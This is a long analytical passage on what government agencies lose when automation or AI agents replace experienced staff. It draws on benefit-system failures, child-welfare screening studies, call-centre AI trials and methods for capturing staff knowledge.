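| MiDAS | How to tell a mistake from fraud | An automatic questionnaire | An appeal judge, April 2014 | The agency's director, after staff raised concerns |
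| Indiana | Each family's circumstances | Call centres and a task queue | The first twelve counties, 2007 | A new agency head, with federal pressure |
| Arkansas | How much help a particular person needs | A scoring formula | Recipients whose hours fell | State and federal judges |
| Phoenix | How pay rules apply to particular jobs | A smaller pay centre and new software | Departments, just before launch | The government, by rehiring, though the backlog remained |

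These five cases became notorious because they failed, so they can't show how often replacing staff goes wrong. But the warnings came strikingly early. Somebody usually knew of the problems within months, and often before the launch.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Instead of the loss of staff knowledge, the cause could be unlawful policy, savings targets, poor software or weak oversight. Each explanation fits some of the cases better than others.

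Robodebt was unlawful from the start, and obeying the law would have prevented most of the harm. But in Arkansas, people would have lost the same hours even if the department had announced its formula properly, and Griffen would then have had no reason to stop it.

Savings targets are harder to separate from lost knowledge as a cause of harm, because agencies often removed the checks to save money. In Robodebt and Phoenix, the agencies were trying to meet a savings target and the missing knowledge led to the harm, so both explanations apply.

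Better software would have prevented much of the trouble with Phoenix. In Arkansas it would have helped people with diabetes or cerebral palsy, but not those whose hours were cut by the lower ceiling. Weak oversight is common to all five cases, but it better explains why the harm continued than why it began. In Indiana, for example, the officials who praised IBM in 2008 didn't cause the first wrong denials.

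Indiana offers the best chance of telling the explanations apart. Its counties all had the same laws, governor and recession, so none of these alone can explain why enrolment fell further where IBM took over. But the IBM counties lost their caseworkers at the same time as they got scanning, new software and jammed phone lines, and Wu and Meyer measured the combined effect. Some of their results suggest that capacity mattered a great deal. Enrolment in food benefits began to recover while the call centres were still running, around the time the state and IBM agreed on a plan of corrections that included more staff and better technology. The recovery slowed after the contract ended. If the missing caseworkers had been the whole problem, it should have sped up once people could meet them again.

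Indiana didn't give any counties the new software while letting them keep their caseworkers, so the effect of losing the caseworkers can't be separated from the effect of the software. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that losing the caseworkers made a badly run project worse, because families had nobody to sort out its mistakes.

### A scandal with the officials still in place

Officials stayed in their jobs in the Netherlands, but the harm was at least as serious. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare allowances, often treating small errors as fraud. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the entire allowance.

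Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the allowance covers 90% of it. A mother receives €9,000 and should pay the other €1,000 herself, but can prove she paid only €800 of it. If her allowance were reduced proportionally, she would keep 90% of €9,800, or €8,820, and repay €180. Under the tax authority's rule, she owed the full €9,000, fifty times as much.

A risk model selected applications for officials to check by hand. It gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The officials were not told why the model had selected a file. But people decided to reclaim everything, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading of the law until 2019. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should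 compensate them, but her managers did not act on it. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following January.

Palmen's experience was much like Colleen Taylor's at Centrelink. Keeping experienced staff does little good if they have to apply a cruel rule, and some of the Dutch officials seem to have applied it willingly.

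### An automation that worked

Massachusetts used to enrol some people with low incomes in free health insurance automatically. If the state had found them eligible but they hadn't chosen a plan, it picked one for them. In 2010 it stopped, and they had to choose for themselves. The economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that this extra step cut enrolment by 33%, and that young, healthy and disadvantaged people were especially likely to drop out. Wu and Meyer cite their study as evidence that automatic enrolment can help.

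This automation needed very little staff knowledge because the state had already established the important facts. A poor choice of plan was also a much smaller mistake than a false accusation of fraud. Someone in Massachusetts who didn't answer a letter still got health insurance, whereas in Robodebt, MiDAS and Indiana she could end up with a debt or lose her benefits. The main risk in Massachusetts was that the state would pay for somebody who had moved away or found other cover.

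## How good experienced judgement is when it is measured

Most of the agencies described so far got into trouble after cutting staff out or overruling them, so these cases may make experienced staff seem right more often than they are. To find out what an agency loses on average when experienced people leave, researchers have to compare those people's decisions with what later turned out to be true. A few studies have done this or come close, most of them in American child protection.

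### Screeners who saw the wrong score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, which it calculates from administrative records. A high score means a child is more likely to be reported again or removed from home. If the score for removal is 18 or more, only a supervisor can decide not to investigate.

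Until February 2019, a fault made the software read some of its inputs as zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could still see the correct records in the county's database. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether screeners would follow a wrong score. It compared the scores shown on screen with what they should have been for 11,802 reports.

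Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but to only about 30% of the rest. Among the families visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Screeners also disregarded some scores that were too high. They sent investigators to 66% of all the families the software flagged for mandatory investigation, but to 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

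The fault didn't affect families at random, so those with understated scores may have been unusual in other ways. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a longer paper with the same main title, adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Screeners still investigated families with understated scores more often than families whose equally high scores were displayed correctly, and the families they investigated were more likely to need services. There were only 41 mistaken flags, but screeners seemed to investigate the flagged families more often than similar families without a flag, and those investigations seemed to lead to services less often, so the flag may have led screeners to open some pointless investigations.

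*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) gives no evidence that years in the job helped screeners spot the score's errors. It compared 11 senior screeners with 16 junior ones, who started after the score was launched, and 49 temporary ones. When the displayed score was too low, the chance of an investigation rose by about 14 percentage points with a senior screener, 15 with a junior one and 14 with a temporary one. The screeners probably caught the errors because they could all read the full records and were free to disagree with the score. An AI agent with the same access might also have caught the errors if it had checked the records.

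The junior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports, and supervisors reviewed everyone's recommendations, so an office staffed only by newcomers might not do as well.

### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' decisions in the same county with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. That policy would have led to investigations of 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The screeners, who could see the scores, investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

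Days before the paper was due at a conference, the county told the researchers that some of the data they had used to identify children and exclude cases were wrong. They reran all their analyses on corrected data and published the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| | Original data | Corrected data |
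|---|---|---|
| Racial gap, score alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, screeners with the score | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Racial gap, screeners before the score existed | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy, score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, screeners with the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about race held up, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say whether the screeners or the software was more accurate. The third row shows that the screeners' racial gap was much the same before they had the score, so their improvement was only over what the software would have done if it had been allowed to decide alone, which it never was.

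Part of the difference in the corrected data may come from setting the threshold at 15. At that level the software would have investigated 58% of children, while the screeners investigated about 47% of the Black and white children. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by having the hypothetical policy investigate as many families as the screeners did. The racial gap was then 15 points for the software and 9 for the screeners, so the screeners still did better, but by less than Cheng and colleagues first reported.

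A smaller gap in investigation rates between groups of children isn't necessarily a better result. Screeners could have closed the gap by deciding at random, and if one group is in more danger, an office should investigate that group more often. Accuracy therefore matters, but it is hard to measure here. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months. An investigation can itself lead to a removal, so the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it.

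The screeners weren't trying to predict removals. In 2021, the researchers watched 13 screeners and supervisors at work. One screener was handling a report about a boy whose family scored 20, the maximum. The boy was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation and wanted to close the report, which could count as a mistake by the software's measure.

Some of the staff's beliefs about the software were less well supported. Nine of the 13 thought it overestimated the risk for families who had used a lot of public services. According to the county's documentation, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The staff may still have been right, as one supervisor pointed out, because other public records could raise the same families' scores. But they couldn't have known this from seeing the scores, and a successor who inherited the belief would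 not know how much to trust it.

### What experienced teams were missing

None of these studies shows whether the screeners' decisions kept children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) comes much closer. It describes a randomised trial in another American county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 reports. The teams could consult a risk score similar to Allegheny's for a random selection of them and worked as usual on the rest.

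Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. Hospitals recorded these injuries independently of the child protection agency. The result means that experienced teams working in their usual way had been overlooking some children in danger.

The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they didn't improve by obeying the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that they talked more about what had changed in a family, perhaps because the score saved them from combing through the family's history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate depends on modelling, because the county could not legally let software decide by itself.

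The trial also found possible racial prejudice in the teams' decisions. Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors. Showing teams the score reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, and Grimon and Mills did not detect an increase in harm. Only 4% of the children were Black, so this finding is tentative.

### Officials who disagree about similar cases

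In Allegheny County, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior child welfare screeners were more likely than junior ones to recommend an investigation at every level of risk. At the average risk score of 13, the difference was about 6 percentage points after adjusting for the details of the report. Supervisors said they sometimes gave senior staff the harder cases, which might explain some of the difference. The study had no reliable record of which children were in danger, so it could not show whether the senior screeners had better judgement or were just more cautious.

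Other studies have found larger differences. In American disability insurance, chance largely determines which examiner gets an application. The economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in 2013 that about 23% of applicants would have been approved by one examiner and refused by another. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported in 2007 that Colombians seeking asylum in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another.

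When two examiners approve different numbers of similar applications, the difference gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose each receives 100 applications, of which the same number deserve approval, and one approves 60 while the other approves 40. Whatever the right number is, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them. If it is 50, each has made at least 10, and if it is 60, the stricter examiner has made at least 20. The two may have made many more, because an examiner can approve the right number of people and still pick the wrong ones.

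The arithmetic holds only if each case has one right answer, and there may be more than one where the law leaves officials discretion. Even so, an agency that replaced all its examiners with a single AI agent could largely stop outcomes from depending on who handles the file. But it would have to decide whose standard the agent should apply, and an agent that copied the stricter judge in Miami would refuse almost everyone.

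### Canada's tax call centres

For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors tested officials' knowledge by phone. They made 167 calls to the tax agency between February and May 2025 and asked general questions, according to Wealth Professional's *Tax filing preparation body slams CRA following scathing auditor general report* (2025). Staff accurately answered only 17% of the questions about individual tax and just over 54% of those about business tax or benefits. Global News (2025) reported that answers about business tax and benefits were complete only about 30% of the time.

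The auditors also tried Charlie, the agency's chatbot, which was right 33% of the time. CJME reported that Auditor General Karen Hogan called this "a little more accurate" than asking a person about individual tax. Neither result is good enough for someone filling in a tax return.

These figures don't measure the value of long experience, because the published results don't separate veterans from recruits. The answers were also in the written rules, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain the staff's failures. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, staff did much better on questions about a caller's own account. They usually have the facts of an account on screen, but for a general question they rely on what they remember or can find.

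The way the agency judged its staff may explain some of the errors. CJME reported that only 9% of their performance score depended on accurate and complete answers, and that keeping to schedule counted for more. People learn from experience when they find out that they were wrong. A call centre worker who gives a bad answer may never hear about it, and could keep giving the same answer for years.

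Charlie followed fixed rules, so its score is weak evidence about current AI. Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) describes a newer chatbot based on generative AI, which the agency planned to extend from 6,000 of its web pages to more than 18,000. Several AI experts thought it risky to turn to AI while the agency's own staff struggled to give accurate answers (CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025)). Their concern is valid if the agency uses recorded calls as examples of good answers. Checked tax guidance would be a much safer source.

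### California's processors and the fraud they looked for

California's unemployment agency provides the clearest evidence that experienced staff can be hard to replace. In the summer of 2020, its computers were sending more than 20,000 claims a day to staff, who had never processed more than 2,400 a day. An experienced processor could handle about 24 a day. Richardson and Pahlka found that hiring more people had slowed some of the work because the agency had taken experienced processors off claims to train the recruits.

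The unit that recalculates benefits grew from 42 people to 557, yet over several days the strike team saw no work in the queue for entry-level staff. Recalculations took two to five times as long as in January. Recruits staffing a telephone line answered 167,443 calls in the first week of August and resolved at most 1.4% of them, almost all from people who needed a new password. Richardson and Pahlka advised against letting recruits work overtime in their first three months, because the overtime created more work for their experienced colleagues. The agency's limits on which tasks each grade could do caused some of the bottleneck, but much of it came from how long the job took to learn.

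The same staff were much less reliable about fraud. In nearly every interview, managers and field staff said much of their job was catching people who claimed in someone else's name. Many believed the tens of thousands of claimants who hadn't answered identity checks were fraudsters. But 7,695 work items were waiting because the claimant's address was too long for the database, so letters to those people would have come back. The strike team also saw unopened mail in the field offices. When the team listened to four calls one morning, staff decided two of the callers were attempting fraud and didn't help them.

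But the agency's records show that staff identified 804 impostors in 183,167 identity cases from May to July 2020. Richardson and Pahlka print this as .04%, but the correct figure is 0.44%, or about one case in 228. They then halve the rate because claimants won 53% of their identity appeals. Halving it is doubtful, since most of the 18,111 appeals must have come from people who were not among the 804. The appeals do show that staff were often wrong to reject the people who appealed.

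Staff caught few impostors, but much of the suspected fraud went through the automatic process without any of them seeing it. Government and industry estimates of California's losses to pandemic unemployment fraud run from about $20 billion to $32 billion, according to CalMatters. Criminals who copied stolen records exactly would match the databases, while honest people who made typing errors or left out a middle name were queued for checking. The staff were therefore right that fraud was a serious problem, but they were looking for it among the wrong claims. State reports later found that the agency had improperly denied benefits to at least a million people.

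Steve Sheehan, a fraud investigator who spent 30 years at the agency, had been looking for fraud in a better place. In late 2014 he began using software that searched for suspicious patterns, such as many claims from one address or applications sent from abroad. It flagged $118 million in possible fraud within three months. Sheehan wanted more investigators and a longer contract, but the agency dropped the software in 2016. It told CalMatters that the costs had exceeded the benefits and that its existing system was catching the same cases. In 2020, California's staff would have given plenty of confident answers about fraud, and seniority alone wouldn't have shown which ones to believe.

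### Which staff knowledge deserves keeping

An agency should preserve the knowledge that helps it make correct and lawful decisions, and discard what is only habit or prejudice. It can tell them apart by turning staff beliefs into predictions and checking whether the predictions come true.

Some staff beliefs are easy to check. California's field staff thought that people who gave a surprising "yes" on the fortnightly form had often misread the question. The agency could ring 200 of these claimants and ask how they had understood it. The belief would be worth passing on to every recruit and AI agent if 150 had misread the question, but staff should stop assuming it if only 10 had.

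Checking whether a mismatched middle initial is a sign of fraud would take far more work. If about 0.44% of claimants are impostors, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only four or five. The agency would need to investigate many thousands of claims, both with and without a mismatch, to see a difference in fraud rates. Those claims must include some that staff would have approved, or the agency won't learn what staff miss. The investigators shouldn't know which claims had the mismatch, since people who expect fraud are more likely to find it.

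The outcome used to test a judgement should also come from outside the office where possible. In Allegheny County, the investigators who decided whether a family needed services worked for the same agency as the screeners and may have shared their prejudices. Hospital records, an employer's payroll or a judge who has heard new evidence are better sources.

An agency can test tacit knowledge in the same way. An adjudicator who senses that a story is false can record her guess before anyone investigates. After a hundred guesses, the agency can see whether she is right more often than colleagues who had only the file. If she is, the agency has a reason to keep her on difficult cases, even though nobody can write down what she knows.

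When a legal term is vague, such as an "unreasonable" pay cut, no later event will show whether an adjudicator applied it correctly. The agency can have ten adjudicators judge the same 50 files separately, then ask those who disagree which fact decided the matter for them. Lawyers can then say whether that fact should count, and appeal decisions may settle some of the remaining disagreements. If the only reason anyone can give for a practice is that the office has always done it that way, it is probably a habit.

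A belief can be accurate and still be unlawful to use. If people of one nationality made more mistakes on their forms, nationality would help predict mistakes, but the Dutch tax authority would still have been wrong to give foreigners higher risk scores. Lawyers therefore have to examine each practice separately from the statistics. They should also examine lenient practices, such as the Danish caseworker's decision to excuse Lene from her job applications. If enforcing a rule does harm, the agency should try to get the rule changed, so that people with stricter caseworkers benefit too.

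Averages are a poor measure of how useful knowledge is when staff need it only once or twice a year. A processor who recognises a rare exception may keep someone from losing their home, but she will barely change the office's error rate. To assess this kind of judgement, the agency has to review past cases one at a time and ask whether she was right and what would have happened without her.

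## What an AI agent can learn from an office's records and staff

After an agency decides which staff knowledge to keep, it still has to get that knowledge into the agent. California's "Stop Payment Alert" items are a good test case because everything staff knew about them fits in one sentence. The item doesn't stop payments, so a worker should look for a real alert on the claim and pay if there isn't one. An agent could learn this rule in several ways, but with most of them it could easily miss it.

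### Manuals, old cases and past decisions

The cheapest way for an AI agent to learn from an office's records is to search its documents. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts each passage of the law and guidelines into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt, and a language model writes an answer from them.

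An agent that searched California's manual for "stop payment" would probably find instructions for stopping a payment. A search returns the passages that best match the query even if none answers the question, so the agent could delay the machinist's payment and cite a page of the manual to justify the delay.

Even complete guidelines can leave people unsure what to do. During the pandemic, the Danish government published 11 pages of guidelines for close contacts of infected people. Chalkidis and colleagues recall that many readers still couldn't tell how the guidelines applied to them and called a helpline, sometimes waiting for hours.

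Chalkidis and colleagues don't want a language model to decide cases, because it can invent legal citations or reasoning. In their design, the model only handles the conversation, while a separate program applies rules that legal experts have encoded. The encoded rules cover part of a 21-page guideline on grants for disabled students. According to page 14, if an applicant ignores a request for information and doesn't ask for more time, the agency decides on what it has, which often means a rejection. The program would apply this rule every time, even to a student whose letter went to an old address, as MiDAS did, unless somebody had encoded that exception.

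Searching old cases as well as manuals helps an agent most when the rules use vague terms. To judge whether a 29% pay cut is "unreasonable", an agent could look up twenty earlier decisions on pay cuts and, if the adjudicators recorded their reasoning, see how they weighed the employer's finances.

A developer can also train a model on thousands of old files until its decisions match the staff's. This can capture knowledge that nobody could put into words. The model would learn from payment records to usually pay claims with the alert item, as staff did, without any explanation. But it would also learn the staff's prejudices, and it can't learn from reasons they never recorded.

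### Interviewing and watching staff

Asking the staff will probably fill only some of these gaps, because experts leave out a great deal when they explain their work. In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the neck, and compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps. On average the surgeons left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions.

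Cognitive task analysis is an interview method that tries to recover these omissions. The interviewer takes the expert through a task step by step and asks at each point what she noticed, what else she could have done and how she chose. This produces a list of actions and decisions that a trainee, or an agent, can follow. In Sullivan's study, surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after this kind of questioning. The full list of steps used to calculate these percentages also came from interviews with surgeons, so it lacked anything that all of them forgot, and they may have omitted more than the figures show.

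Three surgeons are a tiny sample, and a benefit claim is very different from an operation. But caseworkers also take steps they no longer notice, such as ignoring the alert. Interviewing several of them helps, since one may remember a step that another leaves out.

Software can record staff's screens and keystrokes all day, which avoids relying on their memory. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Meta records its employees this way to train agents. In California, recordings would have shown staff dismissing the alert thousands of times. The clerks' copying of red print by hand would have appeared only as a delay before each scan, because the pen and paper were off screen. Recordings would also miss the reason for a click, a question to someone in the next cubicle, and any label that staff pass on only by word of mouth.

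### Written skills and corrections

If someone in the office knows something the agent doesn't, they can write it down for the agent. An "agent skill" is a package of instructions, examples, scripts and other resources for a recurring job. The agent opens it when it gets that job. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer tools for making skills. Another system, COLLEAGUE.SKILL, generates them from an individual's work materials.

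One line in a skill for paying claims would settle how to handle the alert. Because the line is in plain language, lawyers can check it and staff can correct it. Earlier attempts to turn laws into code took immense manual effort, and the resulting code failed on cases that nobody had modelled. Chalkidis and colleagues call this the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Skills take far less effort to write, but someone must still realise that the line is needed, and the agent must recognise which cases call for that skill.

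An agent can also learn from corrections while it is in use. Ekelhart and colleagues give a hypothetical example from customer support, in which an assistant drafts an unsuitable reply and a worker replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs both replies, and a quality team approves the worker's version as an example that the assistant can look up in similar cases. Developers can also train the model on both replies to prefer the worker's, and build the result into the next assistant.

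An agent could learn about California's alert from corrections, but only after it had withheld somebody's money. The claimant would have to complain, and the complaint would have to reach an employee who knew what the item meant. People who wrongly lose benefits often don't appeal, so the agent would get no correction in those cases.

Each of these steps makes the correction harder to undo. Ekelhart and colleagues are mainly concerned about workers' claims to their own expertise, but the difficulty of undoing a correction also matters to an agency that discovers it has been teaching the agent something unlawful. If a court strikes down the hardship exception, the agency can delete it as long as it is only a line in a skill. Once training has absorbed the exception into the model, there is no single item to delete, and current methods for making a model forget something are approximate and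 hard to verify. It is therefore safer to use readable text, rather than training, for any practice that a court might reject.

### What the call-centre studies found

The best evidence that software can pick up tacit knowledge comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 workers who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large software company. The company gradually gave some of them an assistant that suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore.

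Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for the less experienced and less skilled. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. They also began to write more like the best workers. They kept some of the gains when the assistant was out of service, so they had learned from it.

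The developers had trained the assistant on past conversations, labeled with whether the worker solved the problem, how long it took and whether that worker was a top performer. The best workers tended to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, and the model could learn this from examples without anyone writing a rule. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which workers had seldom encountered but the training data still covered. The assistant made no suggestions for problems with too little data.

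The setting was unusually good for learning because most of the work took place in the chat, so the training data contained the questions that led to a diagnosis. A caseworker may diagnose a problem over the phone or by talking to a colleague, and record only the result.

Feedback was also quick, since the company knew whether the worker had solved the problem once the chat ended, after about 40 minutes. An adjudicator may wait months to find out that she was wrong, if she ever does. If people appeal 7% of decisions, as they did with MiDAS's fraud findings, an office that makes 1,000 decisions gets a judge's ruling on about 70. People also seldom appeal decisions in their own favour, so the office hears less about its wrongful approvals. Closed files are a poor substitute for rulings, because a model trained on the fastest closures might learn to skip the phone call to the employer.

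An agency could improve these conditions by recording interviews, with the claimants' consent, and having experienced staff reinvestigate a random sample of decisions. A model would probably learn more from a few thousand decisions checked this way than from a million unchecked ones.

Later trials support the finding about novices but raise doubts about quality. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that gave randomly chosen returns and refunds staff an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution. Staff with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings, and the weakest improved most. But their customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. A benefits office that judged its assistant by satisfaction surveys could miss unsolved problems, since claimants may be pleased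 with a friendly answer that turns out to be wrong.

The best workers did worse with the assistant in both studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small drop in the quality of their work. At Alibaba, the top fifth of workers got lower ratings and more repeat contacts, possibly because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

Another Alibaba trial tested an agent that dealt with customers itself while workers supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats by 647 workers in August 2024. The company had decision trees for common problems, yet it considered fewer than 10% of chats standard enough for the agent. Those chats became shorter, but their ratings fell substantially. The workers could concentrate better on the chats they still handled themselves.

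Software may not help novices if it takes the easy cases instead of giving them advice. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial with 40 sales workers in which a chatbot first filtered out uninterested customers. The less skilled workers became slower because the remaining customers were harder to deal with.

The tools in these studies are far weaker than today's. The first company introduced its assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and Alibaba's agent dates from 2024. A current agent could probably handle many more of Alibaba's chats and get more out of an untidy case file, but it still couldn't recover what was said in a phone call that nobody recorded.

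### Asking staff to train their replacement

Interviews, skills and corrections depend on staff being willing to share what they know. Song and colleagues tested this with 61 full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. Each worked through a realistic problem, such as a private complaint about a manager that the employee didn't want on file. They wrote down what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model turned their responses into a draft skill, which the participants could correct.

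Song and colleagues told about half of their participants, chosen at random, that other professionals would reuse their material, and told the rest that AI systems would. Sharing was agreed to by 30 of the 31 people (96.8%) in the professionals group and 23 of the 30 (76.7%) in the AI group. Those who agreed shared similar kinds of material in both groups. They seemed more reluctant to release their conversations than their written work, although conversations may contain much of what is missing from the files.

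The AI group expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise, rating this 4.07 on a seven-point scale, against 3.10 in the other group. They also expected less control over how their knowledge would be interpreted. Five of them mentioned a fear of being replaced, compared with one person in the other group. Fear of having their advice taken out of context was about equally common in both groups, so it isn't specific to AI. Credit, and the right to correct or withdraw a contribution later, would have done more to increase willingness to contribute in the AI group than in the other group. Some wanted their names on their contributions, and others preferred anonymity.

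The main result depends on only seven refusals in one group and one in the other. The participants were also paid volunteers whose jobs were not at stake. A caseworker whose agency has announced redundancies might be much less willing, or her employer might record her work without asking.

*The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. The economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li showed half of 971 online survey respondents a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's behaviour, including these survey answers. When the economists offered $10 for their past answers, 41% of this group refused, compared with 25% of those who had watched a different video.

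Withholding knowledge can be rational. Suppose ten adjudicators know the same workaround, and their agency offers $1,000 to anyone who teaches it to an agent that could replace all ten. The agency needs only one of them to accept. Anyone who refuses will probably lose her job anyway because someone else will accept, so each has a reason to take the money, even though all ten end up worse off. But if only one adjudicator knows the workaround, the agency needs her for as long as she keeps it to herself, and $1,000 is unlikely to persuade her to share it. An agency that pays people individually will therefore tend to collect widely shared knowledge but miss what only one person knows.

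Cullen, Li and Li argue that workers should bargain collectively over their data. Nobody could then undercut a colleague, and workers would share more data because they would receive part of the gains. Many civil servants already have a union that could negotiate this.

An adjudicator who wants to protect her job can answer every question truthfully and leave out whatever nobody asks about. Willing experts also leave out more than half of some kinds of steps, so her manager would have no easy way to tell whether she was withholding anything on purpose. Staff may also stay silent about a practice because it is unlawful, as the Danish caseworker's arrangement with Lene was, and a promise of job security won't necessarily get them to reveal it.

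Who owns the AI also affects a worker's incentive to train it. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) considers platforms where independent workers create an "AI twin" to scale up their own work. The twin might increase a worker's earnings, though it could also lower what she can charge. A caseworker usually gets no income from her twin, and her agency keeps it when she leaves.

People about to retire have less to lose by sharing what they know, so an agency that is shrinking through retirements could start with them. It could also guarantee contributors' jobs or reward them. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes a year-long trial of rewards that began at a large consulting firm in July 2026. Employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a random half get recognition and better chances of promotion for doing so. If the reward works, the firm will still need to check whether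 people taught their agents anything they wouldn't have put in a manual.

### What each kind of knowledge requires

An agent could plausibly learn much of each of the six kinds of knowledge that came up in the machinist's claim, but it often needs more than information to use that knowledge.

| What staff know | How an agent could best learn it | What else it needs | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
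| Which facts to seek | Guides and recorded interviews | Permission to contact people and wait for replies | Slowly, as work and the law change |
| Which data to distrust | Comparing records with original documents | Access to the originals | As soon as a fault appears or somebody fixes it |
| How vague terms are applied | Past decisions with reasons, and appeal rulings | An official choice of whose standard to follow | When a court ruling or the economy changes |
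| Workarounds for faulty systems | Watching staff, then writing a skill | The right system permissions and a manager's approval | With the next software update |
| Whom to contact | Directories and email records | Colleagues who will answer an agent | When that person moves |
| The history behind a rule | Old memos, and interviews before people leave | Access to archives | Seldom, but it can be lost for good |

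An agent may become better than the staff at learning some things about the office's work. A caseworker has to deal with an employer several times before noticing that it reports its payroll late, whereas an agent with access to the database could check every employer in the state overnight. It could also read forty years of memos to find out why a restriction exists, which few officials have time to do.

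Fact-finding depends much more on authority. Robodebt's designers could have given an agent everything Colleen Taylor knew, but without the power to demand payslips, it could have done no more than she did. In California, an agent that knew how to correct the machinist's start date would still have needed the "skill" that let a worker do it.

Knowing whom to contact may be the hardest kind of knowledge to transfer. A list of names is easy to copy, but staff in California helped each other as a favour, and they might not help in response to an automated email.

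Somebody has to keep renewing the knowledge that goes out of date fastest. Because staff used California's scanner every day, they learned that it could now read red. An agent could notice some changes, for example by testing the scanner with a sample licence each week, but only if somebody had thought to set up the test.

AI agents also need a continuing supply of human judgement to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best support workers increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Later versions of the assistant would have fewer original answers to learn from. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) predicts a similar problem for whole professions, because today's gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI, and firms are hiring fewer juniors to succeed them.

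In an office that no longer has adjudicators, the agent's own decisions would gradually become the old cases it searches. Suppose that in its first month it wrongly treats a 29% pay cut as reasonable. A year later it could find hundreds of similar decisions, all its own, and take them as evidence that the office had settled the question.

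## Who checks an agent after experienced staff have left

Suppose an agent recommends refusing the machinist's claim. Its summary includes the employer's poor finances, the 29% cut and a statement that similar workers accepted it. An adjudicator who has questioned hundreds of employers would want to know where that statement came from. If it came only from the employer, she might call one of the other workers and learn that they had objected too. A reviewer who has never done this work would see a summary that looks complete and a rule that fits it, and would approve the refusal.

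Human review protects claimants only if reviewers can recognise a wrong result. They learn this mostly by handling cases themselves, so an agency that automates the cases takes away that practice.

### How an office loses its reviewers

In a hypothetical office, 40 adjudicators each decide 24 claims a day, the rate of an experienced processor in California, for a total of 960. The agency introduces an agent that drafts every decision. Over a few years, 20 adjudicators leave and the agency doesn't replace them. The other 20 now each review 48 drafts a day, which gives them ten minutes per draft in an eight-hour day. After ten more leave, the remaining ten have five minutes per draft.

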